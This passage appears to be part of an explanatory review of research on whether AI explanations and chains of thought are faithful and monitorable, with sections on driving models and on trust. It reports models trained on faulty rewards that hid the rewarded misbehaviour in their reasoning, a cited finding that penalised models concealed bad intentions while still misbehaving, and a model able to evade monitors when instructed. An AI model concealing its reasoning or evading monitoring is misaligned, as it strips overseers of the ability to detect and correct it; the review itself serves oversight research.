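A good score covers only the influence the experimenters planted. The formula counts the answers the monitor flagged but doesn't check whether they were the right ones, because nobody knows which individual answers the hint caused. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also point out that the test stops working as models improve, because a model that is never misled by a hint produces no changed answers to examine.

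### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need a trick. They reason that anyone who has read a faithful explanation should be better able to predict what the model will do in a similar case. Their test works as follows:

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same real dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age.
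3. Another language model, the predictor, sees the first patient and the first answer, and predicts what the original model will conclude about the second patient. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The original model answers the question about the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the predictor's mistakes that the explanation removes. They call it normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

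$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

Here a is the predictor's accuracy with or without the explanation. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the test to Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 68.3% without the model's chain of thought and 77.8% with it. The chain of thought removed 9.5 of the 31.7 percentage points of error, so NSG was 30%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean that the explanation made the predictor less accurate.

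Mayne and colleagues ran the test on 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, with 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11% and 37%. Their main results concern explanations written for the user, but they reached the same conclusions with chains of thought. These results are better than earlier ones. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it helped to predict the model's behaviour.

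Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car should do if staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to stay on course and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The stated principle was plausible but can't have been the whole reason for both choices. Scores were lowest on moral dilemmas of this kind, at 6% on average, and highest on diabetes predictions, at 43%.

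NSG also measures something looser than faithfulness. To test whether models have special knowledge of their own reasons, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another company or family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the replacements scored 31.7%. In all five families, the replacements achieved around nine-tenths of the original score. The remaining gap of two to four percentage points is evidence of some self-knowledge, but most of the score seems to reflect a sensible account of how a competent model would decide. That account may well be correct without being based on the model's own workings, since models trained on similar text probably weigh symptoms in similar ways.

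Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a more worrying weakness in three small open models. When the second patient's details changed the model's answer, reading the chain of thought made predictions two or three percentage points less accurate. One model dismissed a woman's genetic risk, named her glucose level as the main factor, and concluded that she didn't have diabetes. It then concluded that an otherwise identical patient with a higher genetic risk did have diabetes. A person who asks why the model decided one way and not the other wants to know which factor would have changed the decision, and here the chain of thought pointed to the wrong one.

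### A true account and a useful warning

A system can do well on one of the two tests and badly on the other. The travel agent might choose a hotel because an advertisement recommended it, mention the advertisement in passing, and then give a long invented argument about the location. A monitor looking for the influence of advertising would catch that influence, although most of the account is unfaithful. Conversely, an agent might faithfully record its analysis of a complicated contract, including a mistake, and the monitor might not understand contracts well enough to notice the mistake.

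Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that researchers often treat evidence for faithfulness as evidence for monitorability, and vice versa. They also distinguish both from visibility, which only means that somebody can read the text. Many users see a summary of a model's reasoning, and summarising can remove doubts and changes of mind. A fourth property is whether researchers can find a compact mechanism for the behaviour inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did in the Texas example.

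The researchers support the argument with two case studies. In the first, a model looked for security flaws in computer code. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal most closely associated with identifying a flaw, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is modest evidence that the written step reflected something inside the model that affected its verdict. Three other language models then judged whether the analyses were correct. Even when given the reference answer, they chose the right label 42% of the time, less often than if they had called every analysis correct (53%). Part of the reason is that they were judging whether the reasoning was right, and a written analysis can faithfully report reasoning that is wrong.

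In the second study, a hint from a supposed authority changed some of the model's answers, and a monitor correctly identified which ones. But a simple rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the monitor's success doesn't show that the reasoning text was faithful, or even that the monitor needed it. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity failed to isolate a compact mechanism.

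Comparing a monitor that can read an agent's reasoning with one that can't is important for judging how much readable text is worth. In one test of Astra without written reasoning, the model monitored other agents for sabotage. At a threshold where 1.5% of innocent cases raised an alarm, it caught 54% of the sabotage when it saw only the agents' actions and 99% when it could also read their reasoning. Readable reasoning can evidently be very valuable to an overseer, whether or not each sentence faithfully describes the computation.

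### What shorter reasoning does

Developers have a strong incentive to shorten chains of thought, because long ones take time and computing power. But a model under pressure to be brief might leave out the parts that explain its decision. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three small models on competition maths using three common shortening methods, then repeated both tests. ThinkPrune cuts the text off at a fixed length during training, so a model gets no reward if it hasn't finished. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalises any departure from it. GLP rewards correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem.

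The table shows some of the results. Consistency is how often a model gives its most common answer when it gets the same question ten times.

| Model and method | Change in length | NSG before → after | Consistency before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GLP | −65% | 30% → 33% | 91% → 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, ThinkPrune | −42% | 30% → 30% | 91% → 91% |
| Olmo3-7B, ThinkPrune | −29% | 38% → 39% | 92% → 92% |
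| Qwen3-4B, GLP | −75% | 33% → 23% | 89% → 85% |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 | about −70% | 38% → about 21% | 92% → about 84% |

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations tested. Length was a poor predictor of these drops, which followed the loss of consistency much more closely. If a model gives different answers to the same question, no explanation lets a reader predict them all.

Before the extra training, for example, Olmo3-7B diagnosed diabetes in every patient with a diabetic glucose level and in almost nobody else, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After one version of the L1 training, its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor, but it also diagnosed about half the patients with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. NSG on this dataset fell from 77% to 12%. The text in any single run may have been about as true as before, so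 part of the drop comes from less consistent diagnoses rather than less truthful explanations. Both problems make it harder for a patient to understand the diagnosis.

Monitorability declined less. When the hint was the user's opinion, no model with shortened reasoning scored more than 0.08 below the original, even with 70% less text. Mentioning that the user leans left takes only a few words. On the medical hints, most models lost 0.1 or less, but the strictest length target lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three. For Qwen3-8B, the share of hinted answers whose reasoning left out the hint rose from 6% to 40%. The loss depended mainly on how much shorter the text was than the original model's, not on its absolute length.

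Training a model to write less usually makes its reasoning a worse guide to its decisions, although the text still mostly reveals a planted influence unless it is shortened drastically. A few combinations lost nothing, so a developer has to test each model. These results come from single questions given to models far smaller than the leading ones. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to include long tasks in which an agent pursues a hidden objective, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete them reliably enough to evaluate.

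### Rewards that favour the wrong behaviour

Training can also damage the reasoning when nobody is trying to shorten it. A developer who rewards a programming agent for passing faulty tests may reward it for bad programs. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) deliberately trained models with faulty rewards. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but training rewarded answers that exceeded it. In another, the model compared two responses that people had liked equally, and training rewarded it for favouring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, training rewarded programs that passed some of the tests but failed others. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model with a correct reward.

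The models learned the wrong behaviour, producing it 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for the correctly trained copies. Their reasoning gave little sign of it, and the monitor flagged only 18% of these outputs. The average monitorability score, calculated with the faulty reward in place of the hint, was 0.13. Some models planned how to stay within the word limit and then wrote answers up to three times too long.

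Yan and Hewitt didn't measure NSG. But besides being a poor warning, that reasoning was a poor guide to behaviour, because a reader who believed it would have wrongly predicted a short answer.

These scores are far below those for medical hints, probably because models tend to discuss what is in the prompt. A hint is in the prompt, whereas a reward acts during training and leaves a habit that the prompt doesn't describe. Similarly, a BDI agent can't state why its programmer listed its plans in a particular order unless somebody recorded the reason. An agent's account of its own decision may therefore be least informative about faults in how its developer trained it, which are among the things an investigator most needs to know.

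Yan and Hewitt offer a partial remedy. They gave a language model examples of high- and low-reward outputs, asked it to work out what the reward favoured, and added that description to the prompts during training. The models then began to mention the real objective, for instance by writing that they needed to produce a "buggy solution". Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on which of two scores they used. The method makes bad behaviour visible but doesn't prevent it, and the developer has to collect the examples and retrain the model.

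### Counting the costs

When a model needs a chain of thought to do its task, producing that text requires no extra spending on explanation. Developers do spend more, or give up capability, when they keep the text readable and true instead of choosing a cheaper or more capable option.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per decision but could write only 350. At 50 tokens a second and $2 per million tokens, the longer version would take 20 seconds instead of 7 and add $1,300 to the cost of a million decisions. The extra money is trivial for most uses. The delay is trivial too for somebody booking a flight, but it would be unacceptable in a car that has to brake. In Qwen3-8B's case, the longer text also wasn't a better explanation.

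Reading the text also costs money. A company with millions of users can't have people do it, so it runs a second model over everything the first one writes. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra says the company monitors all external use in which the model operates tools, at "significant compute cost".

A developer who wants a model's written reasoning to stay informative has to avoid some training methods. Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising models for revealing bad intentions in their chain of thought led them to conceal those intentions while still misbehaving. The developer therefore has to leave some unpleasant text alone and correct the behaviour by other means. Very strict length limits are also risky, for the reasons above. Designs that reason internally, without text, could be faster and more capable, but a developer who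 values readable reasoning has to do without them or show that they cause no harm.

The largest potential cost is the "monitorability tax", the price of deploying a less capable model because its reasoning is easier to monitor. A smaller model can sometimes reach the same answers as a larger one by writing more. If the larger model solves a problem in 500 tokens at $10 per million, and the smaller one needs 4,000 tokens at $3 per million, the tax is 0.7 cents per problem plus any extra waiting time. If the smaller model can't solve the problem, the tax is the whole value of the solution.

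*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes extra training that uses neither examples of bad behaviour nor feedback from a monitor, so it doesn't teach a model to satisfy any particular monitor. The training substantially restored monitorability in models where the researchers had deliberately damaged it, and improved it on three benchmarks in models where they hadn't. If this works on the largest models, developers could pay for additional training instead of giving up capability to keep a model's reasoning monitorable, but they would still have to check that the reasoning had become more informative and not just longer.

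### A less readable flagship

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as calling the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It could sometimes avoid detection when testers instructed it to.

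OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This complicates the case for accepting the tax. To take invented figures, if Sol misbehaved in 20 of every 10,000 tasks and a monitor caught 90% of those cases, while Astra misbehaved in 10 and the monitor caught 80%, two cases would go unnoticed with either model. At these rates of misbehaviour, Astra, the less readable model, would be more dangerous only if the monitor missed more than twice as large a share of its misbehaviour as of Sol's.

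But if the method for flagging behavior relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that wrote less incriminating text would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. An outsider would need to know the method before treating the number of flags as evidence that Astra is safer.

Outsiders can currently check little of this. Davies and Bearman audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about five matters: outside access to raw reasoning and design details, readability, faithfulness, how often monitors catch harm, and how much the reasoning helps monitors. All three companies fully report only the last. None publishes a set of tests that covers all three ways reasoning can be unfaithful, and nobody can compare the companies' scores directly because each uses its own tests. In 2025, according to Mayne and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that it had no viable dedicated evaluations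 for faithful reasoning, but its recent system cards include scores for unfaithful thinking. Davies and Bearman report that these scores are improving in its more powerful models.

Other developers have reported problems like Astra's. Google DeepMind describes its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, although its reasoning remains legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman suspect that each company hesitates to make sacrifices for readable reasoning unless it is assured that its competitors will too. They hope that publishing comparable figures would provide that assurance and make a decline embarrassing. OpenAI did publish Astra's decline, drew considerable criticism, and released the model anyway, which Davies and Bearman take as a sign that reputational pressure alone may not be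 enough.

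## What does explaining cost a car or robot that must act at once?

Few customers will mind if a language-model agent takes twenty seconds to write out its reasoning before it books a flight. But a car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second, so if its software takes an extra 0.1 seconds to produce reasons before it acts, the car travels another 1.4 metres before it responds. Braking from that speed takes only about 14 metres on a dry road (assuming a deceleration of 7 m/s²). If the car would otherwise have stopped just short of a pedestrian, a one-second delay means it reaches her before it starts to brake. The hospital robot has more time, because at one metre per second it moves only 10 centimetres in 0.1 seconds.

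These distances matter only if the explanation holds up the action, which depends on how engineers have built the system.

### Three ways to build the car

In the traditional design, a car has separate modules. Suppose it slows down behind a cyclist. A perception module detects the cyclist 22 metres ahead, a prediction module predicts that she will swing out around a parked van, and a planning module selects a lower speed. Each module has to produce its result anyway, because the next one needs it. Copying the results into a trace takes very little time, and software can put them into a sentence while the car is braking. That sentence can be faithful to what the planner received and how it chose, but it can't explain why the perception module detected a cyclist. Winikoff's imagined car had the same limit.

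The modules may make the car drive somewhat worse. A planner that receives only "cyclist, 22 metres" can't take into account that the cyclist has just looked over her shoulder. Mistakes can also build up from one module to the next. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) gives this build-up as a reason why researchers train a single network to turn camera images directly into a path.

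Such an end-to-end network has no readable intermediate results, so engineers have to add an explainer. It could erase the cyclist from the pictures, run the network again and check whether the car still slows down. If one run takes 29 milliseconds, 20 altered versions take about 0.6 seconds, plus the time to edit the pictures. That is too slow to do before braking but fast enough afterwards, and it can faithfully answer one specific question, such as whether the cyclist made a difference. A quicker option is to attach a text generator to the network. In the driving system OmniDrive, however, the path planner doesn't receive the generated reasoning, so text in a design like that can't be a step in the decision, even if it describes the scene well.

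The third design is a vision-language-action model, a language model that takes in camera images and produces both text and a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one that first writes a short account such as "nudge right to avoid construction barriers". A second component then plans the next six seconds of driving from the images, the car's recent motion and that text. Because the text comes first, it could help produce the path and so could be a faithful explanation, but writing it delays every plan.

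### How long the writing takes

NVIDIA found that a driving model running on a powerful graphics card took 29 milliseconds per plan without reasoning and 99 with it. The whole 70-millisecond difference comes from writing 40 tokens. A car at 50 km/h travels about a metre in that time. If it braked 70 milliseconds later, a car that would have stopped just short of a pedestrian would hit her at about 13 km/h. NVIDIA gives 100 milliseconds as the typical limit for real-time driving, which the model meets by 1 millisecond. At the same rate, an explanation of 100 words (perhaps 130 tokens) would take about 230 milliseconds to write.

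Other models are much slower. *Devil is in Narrow Policy* (2026) gives times for its own model, Curious-VLA, which writes a rationale of about 100 words along with other notes, and for several versions of AutoVLA.

| System | Seconds per plan | Distance covered at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 design, no reasoning | 0.029 | 0.4 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, 40 tokens of reasoning | 0.099 | 1.4 m |
| AutoVLA, fastest version | 1.31 | 18 m |
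| Curious-VLA | 1.57 | 22 m |
| AutoVLA, path also written as text | 9.31 | 129 m |

Hardware affects these figures a lot, so the comparison between the two papers is rough. The explanation also isn't always the main cause of delay. AutoVLA's slowest version spelled out its path in text, and switching to special action tokens cut its time from 9.31 seconds to 3.95.

Engineers can avoid the wait in several ways, most of which reduce what the explanation covers. *Accelerating Structured Chain-of-Thought in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) speeds up the writing by generating parts of the text in parallel. It also describes DriveVLM, in which a slow language model does the high-level planning while a fast network controls the car. The slow model can explain why the car is changing lanes, but the fast network produces no text to explain why it brakes suddenly. AutoVLA reasons at length only in complex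 scenes, and according to *DynVLA* (2026), a robot model called OneTwoVLA also uses slow reasoning only when needed. A passenger puzzled by a decision the model classed as easy would get no reasons for it.

A more drastic option is to stop reasoning in words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Driving* (2025) has its model reason in an internal code, proposing short sequences of actions and predicting their results. *LaST-VLA* (2026) also replaces text with internal numbers, and cites two earlier studies in which written reasoning made planning worse in some scenarios. If these designs drive better, cars will also face a monitorability tax, meaning that keeping their reasoning readable will make them drive less well.

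### Does the reasoning improve the driving?

Reasoning could save more time than it takes. If it lets a car recognise half a second earlier that a cyclist is about to swing out, the car gains seven metres in which to respond, compared with the one metre it travels while reasoning. NVIDIA tested three versions of a small model on a set of difficult scenes, measuring the average distance between the path a human driver took and the closest of six predicted paths. The distance was 0.994 metres for the version trained only on paths and 0.868 metres for the version trained to write reasons first, an improvement of about 12%. For a version that named its manoeuvre but gave no reasons, it was 0.928 metres, so about half the improvement came with naming the manoeuvre alone.

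NVIDIA also had the models drive in 75 simulated scenes with dense traffic. The car left the road in 17% of them without reasoning and 11% with it. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scene and well within the margin of error. When NVIDIA left out close encounters from behind, for which the car wasn't responsible, the average distance between incidents was 0.86 km without reasoning and 0.87 km with it. NVIDIA was testing its own product, and the results suggest a modest benefit that is clearest for staying on the road.

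Song and colleagues found no benefit from written reasoning. They trained driving models on about 50,000 recorded situations and tested them in simulation on 14 types of scene. The model scored 92.38 out of 100 when it wrote its reasoning, and a version that didn't scored 92.60. But a version with neither reasoning nor cameras scored 92.54, because it could continue the car's recent speed and direction for the three seconds the test lasted. A test that a model can pass without seeing the road can't show much about the value of reasoning about what is on it. I would therefore give more weight to NVIDIA's difficult scenes on whether reasoning can help, and to Song and colleagues' results on how easily a model can do without it.

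Neither comparison separates the effect of training on explanations from the effect of writing them during the drive. A model might learn to notice cyclists by practising explanations, and then drive just as well without writing any. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) uses language only to prepare its training data. If most of the benefit comes from training, a manufacturer can get it without the 70-millisecond delay, and writing explanations during the drive would need some other benefit to be worth that delay.

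*CoT4AD* (2025) reports that a method called ECoT raised the success rate of OpenVLA, a model for robots that handle objects, by having it reason in several steps before a task. The pause usually does no harm when a robot arm is about to pick up a cup.

### Does the path follow the reasons?

Developers can't read a driver's reasons from a recorded manoeuvre, so they reconstruct them. Song and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a description of each scene and the path the human driver then took, and had it explain the path. *XCoT-VLA* has a few vision-language models infer the reason in a similar way. A car trained on such text learns to write another model's guess at a human driver's reason. This training doesn't guarantee that the car's explanations are faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg warned about text generators trained on people's explanations.

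NVIDIA measured one part of the problem, whether the text and the path describe the same manoeuvre. A set of rules translated each path into basic actions, such as braking or steering left, and compared them with the actions described in the text. They matched in 62% of cases after ordinary training. NVIDIA then trained the model further, rewarding good reasoning as graded by another language model. The grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement with the path fell to 53%, so rewarding explanations for how good they sound can evidently make them less faithful. When NVIDIA also rewarded agreement, it rose to 85%, and the average error of the path fell from 2.12 to 1.92 metres.

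Checking whether the text matches the path is a weak test, though. If the navigation system tells the car to turn left, the text will probably say "left" and the path will go left, even if the model ignores the text when it plans. As with other language models, editing the text is a better test of whether the model relies on it. Song and colleagues swapped the stated decision for an incompatible one from another scene, and the driving score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. In another test, they falsified the car's recent motion so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the text still correctly gave reasons for going left, while the path went right.

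Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful version of the swap in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the text of four existing models and measured how far the planned path moved on average. Even a harmless rewording can shift a path slightly, so they subtracted that effect:

$$\text{effect of edit} = \text{shift after edit} - \text{shift after rewording}$$

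For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives their results for three models on one set of scenes. The last column shows how often, in a separate test, a model that announced a move left or right ended up on that side.

| Model | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Went the way it said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
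| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.005 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's path usually matches its stated decision, but rewriting that decision changes the path only a tenth as much as blanking the cameras. Deleting the text has a larger effect than rewriting the decision, and so does replacing the text with meaningless dots. The path seems to depend more on having some text in that position than on its content.

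Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, responds more to the content of its text. Inserting a false decision into the text moves the car's path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. But deleting the text moves the path hardly more than rewording it, so the model's own reasons seem to add little to what the network already gets from the images. This fits the suspicion that much of the benefit comes from training, although the average shift could be small even if the text matters a great deal in a few scenes.

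In the last column, the Alpamayo models do about as well as a coin toss. The test may partly explain this, because it is based on which side the path ends on. Over six seconds at 50 km/h, a gentle bend with a radius of one kilometre moves a car about 3.5 metres sideways, enough to hide a half-metre nudge around a parked truck. But bends to the left and right should roughly cancel out over many scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5's typical end points after "left" and "right" still differed by only one centimetre.

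*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found that contradictory reasons left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged, but tested this on only one scene. In broader tests, the model correctly answered 37% of questions about cause and effect on the road, such as whether the car would have gone ahead had the light been red. Guessing would have scored 46%, and the general model most similar to Alpamayo-1.5 scored 71%. Some of the shortfall may come from answers in the wrong format, which were counted as mistakes. Still, a different model would be better for answering a passenger's "what if" questions.

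The text has some value even where it doesn't affect the path. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, the new text no longer mentioned it, so the text is at least a reasonable report of what is in view. A passenger can also use AutoVLA's text to predict fairly reliably which way the car is about to go. But an engineer who reads "nudging right because of the truck" shouldn't conclude that the truck caused the nudge until someone has erased the truck and rerun the model. A car could check its text against its path before acting, but with 85% agreement, the check would flag 15 plans in every 100, far too many for the car to brake each time.

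### Recording now and explaining later

A test like erasing the truck takes too long to run during the manoeuvre, so it is more practical to record the data the test needs and run it afterwards. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes the "Molly problem", in which a driverless car hits a girl crossing the road alone and nobody sees it happen. An explanation built from the car's recorded observations and the road rules it applied would help investigators, who don't need it within a tenth of a second.

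A modular car has to store little more than the messages between its modules. A car driven by an end-to-end network or a vision-language-action model has to store the pictures, its motion and the exact version of the network so that engineers can rerun the decision. NVIDIA's path planner starts each plan from random numbers, and unless the car stores those too, a rerun may produce a different path from the one it drove.

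Camera images take up most of the storage. If a car keeps uncompressed images of 448 by 280 pixels from two cameras, ten times a second, it stores about 7.5 megabytes a second, or 27 gigabytes an hour. If it overwrites everything older than five minutes unless something unusual happens, it needs only 2.3 gigabytes. The written reasoning would add only a few kilobytes a second, so there is no reason to leave it out, but it can't replace the images.

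A recording doesn't help a passenger whose car has just braked hard on an empty road. Omeiza and colleagues think that passengers should be able to ask for an explanation of an undesired action as soon as it happens, partly because repeated unexplained failures can destroy trust. A modular car could brake without delay and use its trace to answer a second or two later. An end-to-end car could run a few tests on spare computing power and answer somewhat later than that, if the passenger's question is specific enough to test.

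Even a quick explanation after the event comes too late for someone who has to act on it. Some partly automated cars rely on the person in the driving seat to take over, and that person needs to know that the car has misread an obstacle before the car responds to it. The car can warn them when it plans several seconds ahead, as when it slows for a distant junction. When a child runs into the road, there isn't time for the car to explain anything or for the person to take it in.

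## Do explanations make people trust a system when they should?

Outside emergencies, people have time to hear why a system acted and decide how much to rely on it in future. Advocates of requiring explanations by default expect them to increase trust, but more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy.

### Why more trust can do harm

Suppose a nurse supervises the hospital robot and can overrule its decisions. The robot decides 100 times whether to wait at a doorway or drive through, and it is right 80 times. Because there are only two options, overruling a wrong decision corrects it, and overruling a right one creates a mistake. The table shows invented results for three kinds of explanation.

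| What the nurse hears | Right decisions she accepts (of 80) | Wrong decisions she accepts (of 20) | Total accepted | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 6 | 78 | 86 |
| Reasons that always sound convincing | 78 | 16 | 94 | 82 |
| Reasons that expose mistakes | 78 | 2 | 80 | 96 |

Convincing reasons raise the number of the robot's decisions she accepts from 78 to 94, and would presumably raise her score on a trust survey, but they make the outcomes worse. Reasons that expose mistakes hardly change how many decisions she accepts, but they produce the best outcomes because she accepts the right ones. A researcher who measured only stated trust, or only how many decisions she accepted, would wrongly rank the convincing reasons above the ones that expose mistakes.

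*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as the percentage of an AI's wrong predictions that people accept. The overreliance rates in the table are 30%, 80% and 10%. The opposite mistake, rejecting a correct prediction, is underreliance. Trust is calibrated when both are low, so an experiment can test calibration only if the system is sometimes wrong.

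### The trust hypothesis

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, examine what they call the Explainability-Trust hypothesis: "Explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder." They list dozens of papers that assume it, at least implicitly. They accept that some experiments support the hypothesis but object to it as a general rule, citing contrary experiments, including one in which too much information eroded people's trust and another in which explanations either made no difference to trust or reduced it.

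An explanation may fail to increase trust because the person already trusts the system completely, doesn't understand the explanation, or learns from it that the system has a fault. In the last case the explanation has still been useful, since a nurse who learns that a robot mistakes coats for people should trust its labels less.

Kästner and colleagues want engineers to aim for trustworthiness rather than trust. They define a system as trustworthy to a person in a given context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new program for detecting cancer might be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. An accurate explanation could give the oncologist the missing justification, whether or not it changed her score on a trust survey. Their argument is philosophical rather than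 experimental, and they leave open which explanations provide enough justification. Their practical point is easier to accept. Designers can do a lot about how well a system works, but much less about trust, which also depends on advertising, past experience and what a person's friends think.

A later meta-analysis, *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). Atf and Lewis call this moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in their results. If both measures follow a bell curve, a user who gets a better explanation than average has about a 56% chance of above-average trust, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

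The studies' results also varied more than chance would explain. Atf and Lewis's estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation is close to zero in some settings and nearly 0.4 in others, so the average poorly predicts the effect of any particular explanation. Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust mainly with questionnaires, and the analysis doesn't separate systems that deserved trust from systems that didn't. It therefore supports a weak form of the hypothesis, about stated trust, but doesn't test whether explanations help people match their trust to how much a system deserves.

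Other factors seem to influence trust more than explanations do. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, surveyed 74 people about an imaginary phone assistant that buys a bus ticket unprompted and then explains why. Trust in the assistant correlated with trust in technology generally at 0.46. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents trusted a carbon-footprint tool largely because researchers, not a company, had made it. Detailed explanations of its calculations made little difference.

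### Understanding, and feeling that one understands

*Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* reports a 2025 experiment in which explanations increased trust, whatever their format. Participants used software that applies Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. When the software explained itself with rules, the total score on a trust questionnaire rose from 56.4 to 59.9, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Trust also rose significantly with visual explanations and with explanations in ordinary language.

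*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) suggests that explanations can raise trust by making people feel they understand an AI. When researchers added text written by a language model to charts that explain an AI's decisions, trust ratings rose by 0.255 on average. A statistical analysis linked 0.239 of that rise to participants' feeling that they understood the AI better. But participants rated their own understanding, and people can feel that they understand a machine when they don't.

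Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested a live display that lights up each part of their small tracked robot's plan. The robot drove around a pen looking for people. Half the participants saw only the robot, and half also saw the display, with no further explanation. Participants then answered questions such as "Why do lights flash?" in their own words, and a researcher who didn't know which group each participant was in marked the answers for accuracy.

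| | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|
| Online video (45 people): accuracy out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Online video: felt they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% |
| Science centre (55 people): accuracy out of 6 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Science centre: felt they understood the robot's objective | 50% | 89% |

In both settings the display improved accuracy by about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect given that nobody explained the display to participants. It hardly changed the video group's feeling of understanding, because two-thirds of those without the display already thought they understood the robot, despite scoring below 2 out of 6 on average. Even with the display, some people badly misunderstood the robot, including some with science or engineering degrees who guessed that it was mapping the room or preparing to throw something into a bucket. The experiment is good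 evidence that a faithful display helps people understand a robot, but Wortham and colleagues didn't measure trust, so it doesn't show whether people then rely on the robot appropriately.

Extra detail can also make people feel more confident without helping them. In *Human-agent Explainability*, Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues showed 27 students a simulation of delivery drones. Eleven saw no explanations, eight saw every message the drones produced, and eight saw only messages above a set priority, a filter meant to reduce the workload of an operator supervising many drones. The students who saw explanations rated their understanding higher, with a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for those who saw none.

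Mualla and colleagues conclude that too much detail overwhelms people and that filtering is often preferable. But students who saw every message agreed more strongly that one viewing was enough to understand the simulation (a median of 4 against 3), although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers suggest that a lot of explanation makes people feel more confident. The experiment had only eight students in each group and didn't test what they had understood, so it can't settle how much detail an operator needs.

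### Pancakes and rescue drones

Winikoff tested his explanations on people he recruited online and analysed 104 responses. Each person read what a system had done in six situations, three involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group also got full explanations, another got contrastive ones, and the third got none. The table gives median trust on a five-point scale.

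| System | Contrastive | No explanation | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.5 | 3.33 | 3.0 or 3.17 |
| Rescue drone | 3.67 | 3.5 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

(The paper gives the two medians for full explanations in one order in one passage and the reverse order in another. Both are lower than either median for no explanation.)

Participants trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but neither kind differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. In those same two situations, participants said they preferred the full explanation to the contrastive one, so people's stated preferences are evidently a poor guide to how an explanation affects their confidence.

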